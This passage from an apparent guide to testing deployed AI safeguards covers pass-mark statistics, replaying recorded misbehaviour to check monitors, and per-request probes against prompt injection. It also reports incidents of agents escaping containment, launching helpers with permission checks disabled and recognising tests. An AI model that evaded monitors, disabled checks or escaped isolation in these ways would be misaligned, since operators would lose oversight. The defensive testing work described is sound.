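where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* inputs from *n*. A filter with a 95% catch rate stops all 20 inputs 35.8% of the time, 19 of them 37.7% of the time, 18 of them 18.9% and 17 of them 6.0%. These add up to 98.4%, which is its chance of passing with a mark of 17. The table gives the same calculation for other filters and other marks.

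| True catch rate | Passes at 17 of 20 | Passes at 20 of 20 | Passes at 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 36% | 99% |
| 90% | 87% | 12% | 58% |
| 80% | 41% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.1% | About 1 in a million | Practically never |

A pass mark of 17 out of 20 works well for detecting a filter that has failed almost completely, but it often misses a smaller decline. A filter that now misses one forbidden request in five still passes 41% of the time. Requiring all 20 would catch nearly all such filters, but it would also fail the healthy filter 64% of the time, and staff would soon switch the test off.

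Sending 100 requests instead of 20 solves the problem, but a two-stage test can do so with fewer. The filter passes immediately if it stops at least 19 of the first 20 requests. Otherwise, the tester sends 80 more, and the filter must stop at least 90 of all 100. A healthy filter then passes about 99% of the time and needs 41 requests on average. The filter that has slipped to 80% passes only about 7% of the time.

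The two-stage test counts the first 20 results in the final score. Retesting a failed filter on 20 new requests and ignoring the first results would be too lenient, because a filter that blocks 80% of such requests has a 65% chance of passing at least one of two sets.

Plainer requests allow a stricter pass mark. If a healthy filter stops 99% of them, it will stop at least 19 of 20 about 98% of the time, so the mark can rise from 17 to 19. But a filter that has become worse at stopping subtle requests may still stop 99% of plain ones, and it would then usually pass this test. Before setting the mark, the tester should measure the catch rate by running the requests many times through a filter known to be healthy, because a guessed rate can make the mark far too strict or too loose.

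The harmless requests need a pass mark too. If the mark is at least 19 of 20 let through, a healthy filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests will meet it about 98% of the time. A healthy system then passes both parts of the test about 97% of the time, so roughly one healthy deployment in 30 fails. This is tolerable for a company that releases a new version every week, but not for a system that starts 20 times a day. Such a system can send only the marker and a few very plain requests at each start, and run the full test when something changes.

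### How many inputs a stronger claim needs

A filter that stops all 20 requests could still miss one forbidden request in eight. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent inputs is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is about 14% for 20 inputs.

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 inputs without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If the filter misses one, the tester needs 473 inputs in total. With no misses, the number of inputs needed is about 3 divided by the claimed maximum miss rate, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 inputs.

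These numbers hold only if each input is drawn independently and at random from the traffic the claim covers. Ten requests, each worded 30 ways, don't meet this condition. If the filter recognises a request in one wording, it will probably recognise it in the other 29, so the sample is much closer to ten independent inputs than to 300.

OpenAI tested a monitor for its internal coding agents on 21 real transcripts of seriously misaligned behaviour, running each transcript through the monitor ten times. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged 97.6%, which works out to 205 of 210 runs. The repeated runs show how consistently the monitor judges these transcripts, but they don't add to the number of transcripts tested. All five misses could come from a single transcript that the monitor flags half the time. Even a perfect score on 21 independent transcripts would be consistent, at 95% confidence,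 with a miss rate of up to about 13%.

Real samples of forbidden requests are hard to get. The filter's own log of blocked requests supplies some, but only ones the filter has already stopped. A better sample would include requests that users reported, that reviewers found in randomly chosen conversations, or that a different filter caught. It would still contain only past requests, and people trying to get past the filter change their methods.

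The measured miss rate also depends on how difficult the test cases are. OpenAI warns that its cybersecurity test sets for GPT-5.5 consist of challenging cases and do not represent ordinary use. Hard cases may overstate the miss rate for ordinary traffic, while blatant cases will understate it.

A fixed test set that began as a random sample gives fair evidence of a filter's miss rate the first time it is used. After that, developers may fit the filter to the set, so its score rises faster than its actual performance. The set can still show whether something that used to work has broken. OpenAI uses old jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) this way with Astra, and has a separate set to measure how well the training generalizes. Half of the prompts in that separate set come from an automated attacker that was not used to produce the training data.

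### A procedure for an AI monitor

An AI monitor checks what an agent does, so the known-bad input is an action. Some monitors check the action before it happens. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions. Other monitors read the agent's transcript during or after the work and send an alert. The tester has to find out which kind is installed, because a monitor that reads the transcript after an action cannot stop that action.

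Suppose an agent maintains a company's customer records.

1. Create a decoy file of invented customers that the agent must not send out, and set up an outside address that the tester controls.
2. Record a session in which an agent sends the decoy to that address, and a near-identical one in which it sends a permitted report to a permitted address. If the monitor also reads the model's reasoning, the recordings must include the reasoning.
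3. Feed each recording into the harness at the point where the model's output normally enters, under the account the agent will use. Repeat it by every route the agent has, including through a helper agent that it starts.
4. Check whether the decoy arrived at the outside address, what the monitor decided, and whether an alert appeared in the queue that reviewers read.
5. Start the agent only if the monitor did its job on every route. For a monitor that judges actions beforehand, the decoy must not have arrived. For one that only raises alerts, the alert must have reached the queue within the deadline. In both cases, the permitted report must have gone through without an alert.

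Replaying recorded misbehaviour is a more dependable test of a monitor than asking the agent to misbehave, because a recording produces the same actions every time. The agent might refuse, which would leave the monitor with nothing to detect, or it might recognise the test. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use.

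The helper agent belongs in the test because, during internal use of its Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model launched helpers with permission checks disabled. A test of the main agent alone would pass even if the monitor didn't cover helpers.

A monitor can also flag behaviour without the flag reaching a reviewer. OpenAI's internal monitor grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review grades 3 and 4. To simulate a new kind of misbehaviour, the company removed each category in turn from the monitor's instructions and ran it again on behaviour of that category. The monitor still gave at least grade 2 to 95% of the behaviour that had previously received grade 3, but it gave grade 3 to less than half. A tester who counted every flag would report a 95% success rate, although most of those flags would not have reached reviewers. In April 2026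 OpenAI was developing extra stages to escalate unusual cases with lower grades.

A start-up test should use a forbidden action that plainly deserves the highest grade, and the monitor should pass only if the alert appears in the reviewed queue with that grade. If the action were borderline, a healthy monitor would often fail the test. On 63 borderline transcripts, OpenAI's monitor gave grade 3 or higher only 69% of the time.

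When a person must respond to an alarm, the deadline has to reflect how quickly the harm can happen. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then set new targets for its monitors. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and staff should pause the work if they cannot rule out danger within another 30 minutes. An agent could copy the customer records many times in that hour. A company that needs to prevent the copying has to block the action itself, and can use the slower monitor to catch what the block misses.

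If the monitor fails the test, the launcher does not start the agent. If the monitor stops working later, the agent needs to be shut down in an orderly way. OpenAI applied a similar rule internally while developing Astra. It required monitoring whenever the model was used with tools, and paused any work that did not comply until it was monitored.

### Springdrift's test on every request

A start-up test is not enough when the safeguard is itself a language model. The model may work properly at launch, but a later message could contain instructions that hijack it, and it might then approve that message. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that runs a single agent for weeks at a time and checks for this danger on each request.

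Before the safety model scores an incoming message, Springdrift puts newly generated random strings in the model's context and runs two probes. One tests whether the model follows injected instructions instead of its own, and the other tests whether a random string leaks into the model's output. If either happens, the system rejects the message without scoring it. Because the strings are new each time, an attacker cannot prepare an answer in advance.

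The probes can reveal that a message has taken control of the safety model, but they don't test whether the model blocks dangerous requests. A model that resists hijacking but approves every dangerous request would pass them. Springdrift would still need to send a plainly forbidden message at start-up and check that it is blocked.

Springdrift treats an error during a probe as inconclusive, so the message goes on to the next check. After three failed probes in a row, it warns the operator that the safety model may be degraded. In a complete outage, the warning comes almost at once, but with an intermittent fault it can take much longer. If one probe in ten fails at random, it takes about 1,110 probes on average to get three failures in a row, and about 111 probes will have failed by then.

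The practical reason for this leniency is that rejecting a message after each failed probe could have made the agent unreliable. The whole system recorded 714 model timeouts in a 23-day trial. But if an attacker can write a message that makes the probe fail, that message avoids the probe. A compromise would be to repeat a failed probe once and hold the message if the repeat fails too. If one probe in ten fails at random, this would hold only one message in 100. Counting all failures in the last 100 probes, instead of only consecutive failures, would also reveal an intermittent fault much sooner.

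Springdrift also illustrates why a test needs harmless inputs. On 5 April 2026, a new bug made the gate that checks the agent's answers reject all of them, even one-word acknowledgements. The agent's log showed a sharp rise in a measure based on rejected work, and the operator found and fixed the bug. Testing the gate with one harmless reply after the faulty change would have revealed the bug before the agent went back to work.

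When the operator is typing to the agent, only fixed rules check the agent's answer, because the operator is expected to judge it. Answers to emails and scheduled jobs also go through the model-based check, so a test typed at the keyboard would not test that check. Brady's evidence comes from one installation with one operator, so it illustrates the design better than it shows how well the probes work.

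### What laboratories publish about installed safeguards

AI companies publish long reports on how well their safeguards perform, but little about how they confirm that an installed safeguard is switched on. Many of their safety tests deliberately leave the safeguards out. For example, OpenAI runs most of its tests of Astra's answers to harmful requests without the filters used in deployment, to learn how the model behaves on its own. Those tests would not reveal a missing filter.

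OpenAI came closer to a blocking test with GPT-5.5. Outside experts searched over several campaigns for ways to make the model help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI then tried the serious jailbreaks they had found against the "final launch configuration", and reports that the safeguards blocked all those it had verified. This was a known-bad test of the system users were about to receive. The system card does not give the number of jailbreaks, so readers cannot work out what miss rate the result allows.

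The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to check the same launch independently. In six hours, its experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify the final safeguards. The public account does not explain the problem. The episode shows that even a planned check by a specialist institute can end up testing the wrong configuration, though it is not evidence that the launched safeguards were off. Sending a few known-bad inputs as soon as AISI received the new version might have revealed the problem in time to fix it.

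In the clearest published case of a safeguard being off, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms for eleven months. Anthropic's May 2025 report on these safeguards has sections on automated tests and red-teaming of the classifiers before release, and on continuing assessment afterwards. Its February 2026 risk report again listed real-time classifiers among the company's protections but did not cover the contractor platforms, according to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026). Tests of the classifiers could not show that they were off on platforms the assessment had left out.

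During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was deliberately running its models without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, because it was measuring how well the models could attack computer systems. It relied on isolation to contain the agents, but they found a way out. OpenAI later concluded that the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, and an alert might not have been enough. On 27 June, eleven days before the agents began the activity that led to the break-in, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to an evaluation and decided they did not need to stop it.

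Developers also find faulty safeguards by accident. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 recorded rare cases where the model worked around "broken permission hooks", the points where a program should ask before the model acts. The monitoring, itself a safeguard, revealed the fault in the hooks only after the model had exploited it.

Both companies have since announced checks that resemble blocking tests. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, and is developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems. It argues that checking a protection once is not enough, because accidental gaps appear as systems change. Anthropic is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It has also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit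 to a set of practices. The new measures include technical verification that a test environment is isolated, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

These announcements leave out details another operator would need to copy the checks, such as the inputs, the routes and the pass marks. Public evidence of how well safeguards work in use is also scarce. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, attribute this partly to the pace of development, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions and to collect data on them systematically. To find out whether a particular filter is on, an operator will usually have to send it an input it should block.

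## What a pass misses and how the test can do harm

A start-up self-test has its own code, settings and routines, and any of these can fail. A faulty test can pass a broken safeguard, and a badly run one can switch off a working safeguard or cause the harm it was meant to simulate.

### A check that skipped itself

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated patients with electrons or X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each. In a third position, the turntable put a mirror in the beam's path so that the operator could use a light to line up the machine with the patient's body. Firing the beam in that position was extremely dangerous, so the software had to check the turntable's position first.

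Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* how this check failed. During set-up, the program ran the same routine several hundred times while it waited for everything to be ready, and each time it added one to a counter. Another part of the program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero, because zero meant that the settings were already consistent. But the counter was one byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

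On 17 January 1987, an operator at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, gave the "set" command at exactly that moment, with the mirror still in the beam's path. The patient should have received 86 rads (an older unit of radiation dose) but may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April of complications related to the overdose.

AECL's engineers tested the machine, and it seemed to work perfectly. According to Leveson and Turner, the engineers could not reproduce the fault and spent a week checking the hardware before they found the error in the software. Even a tester who deliberately left the turntable in the wrong position would usually have seen the check work. If the command falls on a random pass, the check fails on average once in 256 attempts, so a tester needs 766 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

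AECL repaired this by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero number on each pass. A start gate can avoid this kind of fault by requiring a fresh reading that shows the turntable in the right place. The Therac-25 treated a missing check as a good result, much as Wu's system did with its 67 empty checks.

A single trial of a start-up test against a deliberate fault would probably have missed this error too, so developers should repeat the trial many times, at varied moments. In software, 766 trials of ten seconds each take only about two hours.

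A test can also miss a fault by running too slowly. A different bug caused two fatal overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. If the operator corrected the treatment settings within about eight seconds, the program missed part of the correction. After the first accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error. After the second, the hospital's physicist and the operator found that they could reproduce it only by editing the settings quickly. A test script that pauses between steps would miss such a fault, so some runs should go as fast as real use.

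The best protection against errors in test code is a second safeguard that does not use that code. An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same bug as the machine in Tyler, but separate hardware circuits kept its beam from turning on. According to Leveson and Turner, a physicist in Chicago noticed that whenever new students used the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. The physicist traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings, and so to the bug. The hardware had prevented any injury and made the fault visible. An AI agent's operator can get similar protection by blocking network traffic outside the agent's container as well as inside it.

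### A switch that a test could leave off

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. Shortly after three in the morning, the tank's gauge stuck, so the alarms that depended on it did not sound. A separate high-level switch should then have stopped the flow and sounded an alarm, but it did not react. Petrol began to overflow at about 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, just after six. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one, and the fire burned for five days.

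The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by Britain's safety and environmental regulators, explains why the switch failed. In normal use, the tank's floating lid would rise with the petrol and lift a weight, which set off the switch. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, added a lever so staff could test the switch without filling the tank.

| Position of the lever | Effect on the switch at Buncefield |
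|---|---|
| Raised | Sets off the alarm, as the floating lid would |
| Horizontal | Lets the switch work normally |
| Lowered | Disables the switch |

The lowered position existed because other customers used the same model to detect low fuel levels, and they tested it by lowering the lever. The lowered position had no use on this tank. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal after each test, but the contractor that installed and maintained the switch apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering, and did not fit it. After the periodic tests, the lever remained either lowered or free to fall into that position.

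Raising the lever tested the alarm circuit but not whether the switch would work afterwards. The next test would have begun by raising the lever again, so it would probably have passed even if the switch had been off since the previous test.

The formula for the value of a pass assumed that testing does no damage. Suppose instead that each test has a probability *q* of leaving the safeguard off until the next test. If the test is otherwise perfect, the average probability that the safeguard is not working becomes about

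λT/2 + q

In the earlier example, with a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, the average probability that the safeguard is unavailable is 0.0088 when *q* is zero. If *q* is 0.01, meaning one test in a hundred leaves the safeguard off, the probability rises to about 0.019. Testing daily lowers it only to about 0.010, because more frequent tests don't reduce *q*. At that point, the operator should work on making sure each test ends with the safeguard back on.

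TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. The pin is better than an instruction to refit the padlock because it still works when someone forgets or misunderstands the instruction.

Tests of AI safeguards also need temporary changes. The tester may turn off the fallback to a second model, exempt a marker from the step that cleans incoming text, or replace a live service with a stand-in. If any of these changes stays in place, the system may run with weaker protection than before the test. The launcher can prevent this by making the changes in a temporary copy of the settings and deleting the copy afterwards.

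Testers have to make some changes in the real system. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests*, an article on testing industrial safeguards, includes returning the system to service as a step in the test procedure. For an AI safeguard, the tester can finish by restoring the normal settings and sending one more known-bad input. Staff at Buncefield could have made the same check if they had been able to lift the weight itself after returning the lever.

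### Containing a live test

If the safeguard is broken, an input it was meant to block may do damage. A tester who checks a block on deletions by having an agent try to delete the customer database could lose the database. The tester should therefore assume that the safeguard will fail and choose an input that would do no harm if it got through.

| Safeguard | Known-bad input | What limits the damage if the safeguard fails |
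|---|---|---|
| Filter on weapon requests | A plain request for a recipe | The test program cuts off the answer as soon as it begins and deletes it |
| Block on sending out data | An attempt to send a customer file | The customers are invented, and the tester controls the address |
| Block on deletions | A command to delete a database table | The table is a spare copy |
| Block on large payments | A transfer above the limit | Both accounts belong to the company |

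The substitute must be under the same rules as the original. For example, if the rule against deletions names only the real table, it will not protect the copy, and the test will fail even though the safeguard works.

Containment can fail too, as it did before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists more isolated test environments among the changes the company is making in response.

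The order of the tests can reduce the danger. For an agent that handles customer records, a sensible order would be:

1. From inside the test environment, try to reach a harmless outside address that should be blocked and one that should be open. Stop if the blocked address answers or the open one does not.
2. Start a dummy session that does nothing harmful, and end it with the emergency control.
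3. Send a private marker by the route that real actions take. The marker should be private because outsiders can use a public one to stop the service.
4. Have the agent's harness attempt the forbidden action with the decoy file, then a similar action that the safeguard should allow.
5. Remove the decoy, restore the normal settings and send the marker again.

Each step runs only if the one before it passed. By the time the tester attempts the forbidden action, the earlier steps have shown that the environment is isolated and that someone can stop the session. If the marker gets through in the third step, the safeguard is probably disconnected, and there is no reason to risk the fourth.

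Containment usually makes a test less realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe this problem for coding agents at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Rebuilding every outside service an agent might use is often impractical, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

They solved this by having a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave this simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to tell a real session from a simulated one. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A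 contained test can therefore look realistic, at least to that judge, but building this one took considerable work and access to OpenAI's own records.

### Systems that recognise a test

Starting with its 2009 models, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognise an official emissions test. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds, while its steering wheel hardly moves. The software detected these conditions from cues such as speed and steering, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which accused the company in September 2015. Volkswagen then said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

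Researchers at West Virginia University had already helped reveal the problem by measuring emissions on the road. Repeating the laboratory test, however accurately, would not have revealed it, because the cars really were cleaner in the laboratory.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test. Language models can often recognise a test without anyone building in that ability, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

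In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model a few questions about where each transcript came from. They scored the answers by the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

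An earlier study, published by Needham and colleagues in 2025 and summarised by Li and colleagues, supported the same conclusion. Its best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the difference in scores does not measure how much models improved in between.

Some tests are much easier to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts from six groups of conventional tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or requests to create a file called "solution.py".

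These results show what models can do when someone asks them directly. It is less clear how often they notice a test unprompted and change their behaviour because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

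OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of these tests, which consisted of many variants of three extreme scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's output often included remarks that the scenarios seemed to be tests, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real case.

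Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes an analysis of the model's internal signals, mostly on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged. In some transcripts, an early version of the model seemed to regard the setting as fake and the request as a test of whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. A model that believes the setting is fake may see no harm in complying, so a test can make it look worse than it is.

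### When the monitor is itself a model

An AI monitor normally reads and classifies transcripts, and deciding whether one comes from a test is a similar task, so a monitor could probably recognise a crude test recording. Neither Li and colleagues nor Williams and colleagues measured whether a monitor's verdicts change when it recognises a test, so the size of the effect on a start-up test is unknown.

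If a monitor can recognise a start-up test, the test gives weaker evidence about the monitor's judgement in real use, but it can still detect some faults. A disconnected monitor never receives the test recording, so it cannot react to it. If the system does not act on the monitor's verdicts, the forbidden action happens whatever the verdict.

Suppose a monitor stops 99% of the forbidden actions it classifies as tests, but only 70% of the others. If it labels transcripts as tests at the same rates as GPT-5.2 did, it will stop nearly 99% of forbidden actions in a conventional test, easily enough to pass, but about 72% in real use.

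The tester can make a test harder to recognize by building it from real work. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the resulting transcripts as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. To test a monitor, the tester can take a recorded session from the company's own agent and replace only the last action with a forbidden one.

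The forbidden action may still reveal the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks for which companies probably do not yet use models, so a model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test. A start-up test can usually avoid this by using a forbidden action that could happen in ordinary work, such as sending a customer file to the wrong address rather than taking over a power station.

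An operator can also measure how recognisable the recordings are, for example by mixing them with real sessions and asking a separate copy of the monitor's model which are tests. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well for one model could be close to useless for another, so the operator should try several questions. They also found that the style of the model that produced a transcript affected the answers, so the recordings and the real sessions should come from the same agent.

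A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading the monitor's explanations is not enough to rule this out. With open models, anyone can also examine the internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal signals of each of six open models, and all six classifiers distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance.

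A monitor may also judge some agents more leniently than others. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, and told it either that Claude had produced them or that another company's model had. It was more lenient when it believed the author was Claude, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10. That difference is too small to matter for a blatant test action, but it could matter in borderline cases. Leaving the agent's name out of what the monitor reads takes almost no effort.

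For the most harmful actions, an operator should not depend on a model's judgement alone. A fixed rule that blocks transfers to any unlisted address treats a test and a real theft the same way, unless somebody writes an exception for the test.

### When a pass replaces a closer look

A pass on fixed examples is weak evidence that a filter will block inputs written to defeat it. Anthropic tests robustness to such inputs separately from its standard set of harmful requests. A team that sees the self-test pass at every start may decide it no longer needs robustness tests, or may dismiss signs that something is wrong.

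Something similar happened in Yakima more than a year before the fatal overdose there. In September 1985, AECL added safety devices to the hospital's Therac-25 and told users that the changes made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. That December, a patient developed a striped burn on her hip after treatment. The hospital's staff looked for other causes and even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but they did not.

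The hospital's physicist later wrote that, with such an improvement in safety, the staff did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned. AECL also told them in writing that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the injury. The staff recognised the injury as an overdose only after the second accident, in 1987. AECL's figure came from an analysis rather than a start-up test, but a long record of passed tests could also lead people to doubt that a malfunction caused an unexpected injury.

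At Buncefield, maintenance tests indicated that the high-level switch worked, but operating staff reported that it did not, according to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers. The Competent Authority found that the depot's audits checked whether safety systems were in place, but not whether anyone used them or whether they were effective.

Dropping the quick test would not solve this problem, because deeper evaluations can miss a safeguard that is switched off, as Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were on its contractor platforms. The quick test is worth running as long as the operator reports it only as a check for gross failure.

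A status page that shows only the word "safe" can lead people to read too much into a pass. A better entry for the chemistry tutor would be: "At 9:02 the filter stopped three plain weapon requests sent through the web page. This test does not measure how many other weapon requests the filter misses." The entry should also name any routes the test left out, such as the phone app.

The operator should schedule deeper evaluations separately, so that passing the self-test never postpones them. Passes should not delay the investigation of complaints either. In the earlier example, a pass lowered the chance that a filter was broken from 5% to about 1.6%. Suppose a student then reports that the tutor answered a plain weapon request, and that such a report is 50 times as likely if the filter is broken. That chance rises to about 44%, so the company should close the tutor until someone has found out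 what happened.

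## Judging another party's claim that its safeguards were tested

Suppose a school district is considering buying the chemistry tutor, and the company says that it tests all its safety filters before every release. The company may mean that it sends 40 requests through the student's page and keeps the new version closed if too many go wrong, or that a script checks whether the filter's process is running. The district, an auditor or a regulator can find out which by asking the questions below.

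| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Answer that needs a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Which failures should the test reveal? | A written list of failures, the test for each one, and the failures that no test covers | "It checks that the filter works" |
| Which inputs does the tester send? | Samples of known-bad and known-good inputs, with the response to each | A pass rate alone, or bad inputs alone |
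| Through which path? | A list of every route that users can take, with a separate result for each | "We send them to the filter" |
| On which build? | Versions of the model, filter and policy in the test record that match those now in use | A benchmark score or a result from an earlier release |
| With what pass mark? | A mark that someone set before the test, and the results of every attempt | "It passed" |
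| What happens when the test fails? | The launcher's log of a start that it refused, and a list of overrides | "The team gets an email" |
| When did the test last fail? | The date, the cause, the repair and the test that followed it | "Never" |

The district should ask for a list of failures first because it needs that list to judge the other answers. If the list includes a phone app that bypasses the filter, but every test result comes from the web page, the test cannot reveal that failure.

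The record of one release is better evidence than a general description, and the district should choose which release. It can also compare the list of routes with other sources. If the company's brochure advertises a phone app that the list omits, the app may be untested. For an AI agent, the best evidence about routes is a record that the safeguard did not produce, such as the kernel record that guardscope compares with a control's log.

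Even specialists can end up testing the wrong build, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.5.

The number of attempts matters because a weak filter will eventually pass if the company keeps trying. With a pass mark of 17 out of 20, a filter that stops only 80% of forbidden requests has about a 93% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

The company may have a good reason to keep its test inputs private, since outsiders could misuse a marker or learn which requests the filter expects. It could still let the district read them at the company's office without taking copies. With the company's agreement, the district could also write a few plainly forbidden requests, each with a harmless counterpart, and send them from an ordinary student account. The filter's developers will not have seen those requests, so they cannot have fitted the filter to them.

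### A record without failures

A long record of passes looks reassuring, but the test may be checking nothing, like the 67 empty checks in Wu's agent system.

The district can use the pass mark to judge whether a clean record is plausible. A healthy version of the chemistry tutor passes its full test about 97% of the time, so the chance of 100 passes in a row is about 5%, and of 200 in a row about 0.2%. If the company shows 200 passes and no failures, it may be repeating failed tests until they pass, deleting the failures or running a test that checks nothing. Its filter may also be better than it estimated, which it can show by measuring the catch rate again.

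A clean record is harder to interpret when the test uses only a private marker, because a working filter should stop the marker every time. Suppose one release in 100 breaks the filter in a way that the marker would reveal, and the district thinks there is a 10% chance that the test is dead. A dead test would pass every release, but a working test would also pass 50 in a row about 61% of the time, so 50 passes raise the chance that the test is dead only to about 16%. After 500 passes, the chance is about 94%. These figures depend heavily on how often releases break the filter, which the district can only guess.

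Other details can show whether a test ran at all. Forty requests to a language model take time, so a test that finished in a tenth of a second probably sent none of them. If another company hosts the filter, its usage records should show the requests at the time of the test. The district can also compare the number of test results with the number of releases, because missing results may be failures that somebody removed.

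### Asking for a deliberate break

A deliberate break gives quicker and stronger evidence than a long record. The district asks the company to damage the safeguard in an isolated copy and then watches what the test does. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. The company makes a copy of the version now in use, with the same test and the same launcher.
2. The district chooses a fault from the company's own list of failures. One engineer introduces it without telling the people who run the test.
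3. Those people start the copy in the usual way. The test must fail, and the tutor must stay closed.
4. The engineer undoes the fault, and the same people start the copy again. This time the test must pass.
5. The district checks that both results appear in the company's ordinary record.

The pass in the fourth step matters because a test that always fails would also satisfy the third step. For the same reason, the district can include a trial in which the engineer changes nothing.

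Introducing one or two failures does not show how many the test can detect. Suppose the company lists seven failures but its test can detect only four. If the district picks two of the seven at random, there is a 29% chance that the test detects both. Trying all seven in a software copy should take little longer than trying two.

A small customer may not have enough influence to get a demonstration, but it can still ask for the record of the last time the company deliberately broke its own safeguard, including the fault introduced, the failed test result and the blocked start. A company that has never done this does not know whether its test can detect a broken safeguard.

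### Proof-of-Guardrail

All this evidence comes from the company, and the district has to trust that the tutor it uses is the one in the records. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove to a user that a particular guard program ran before an AI agent's response reached them. The proof relies on hardware attestation, and the developer does not have to reveal how the agent works.

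1. The developer puts a public guard program and its settings inside a wrapper program, whose code is also public. The wrapper handles everything that goes into and out of the agent, including its tool calls.
2. The developer loads the wrapper into an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the wrapper, called a measurement.
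3. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper. The measurement does not cover the agent, so its instructions can stay secret.
4. A user sends a message, *x*. The wrapper runs the agent under the guard and produces a response, *r*.
5. The wrapper asks the hardware for a signed document. It contains the measurement and a second fingerprint, Hash(*x*, *r*), which the wrapper computes from the message and the response.
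6. The user checks that the signature is genuine, that the measurement matches the published wrapper, and that the second fingerprint matches the message and response they can see.

The measurement would not match if the developer had altered the guard, and the second fingerprint would not match if the developer had changed the response afterwards. The developer cannot forge the document because only the hardware platform holds the signing key. The user still has to trust that platform, which was Amazon's cloud in the experiments.

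Jin and colleagues tested the system by tampering with it. They changed a line of the guard's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100. The user's check detected every change.

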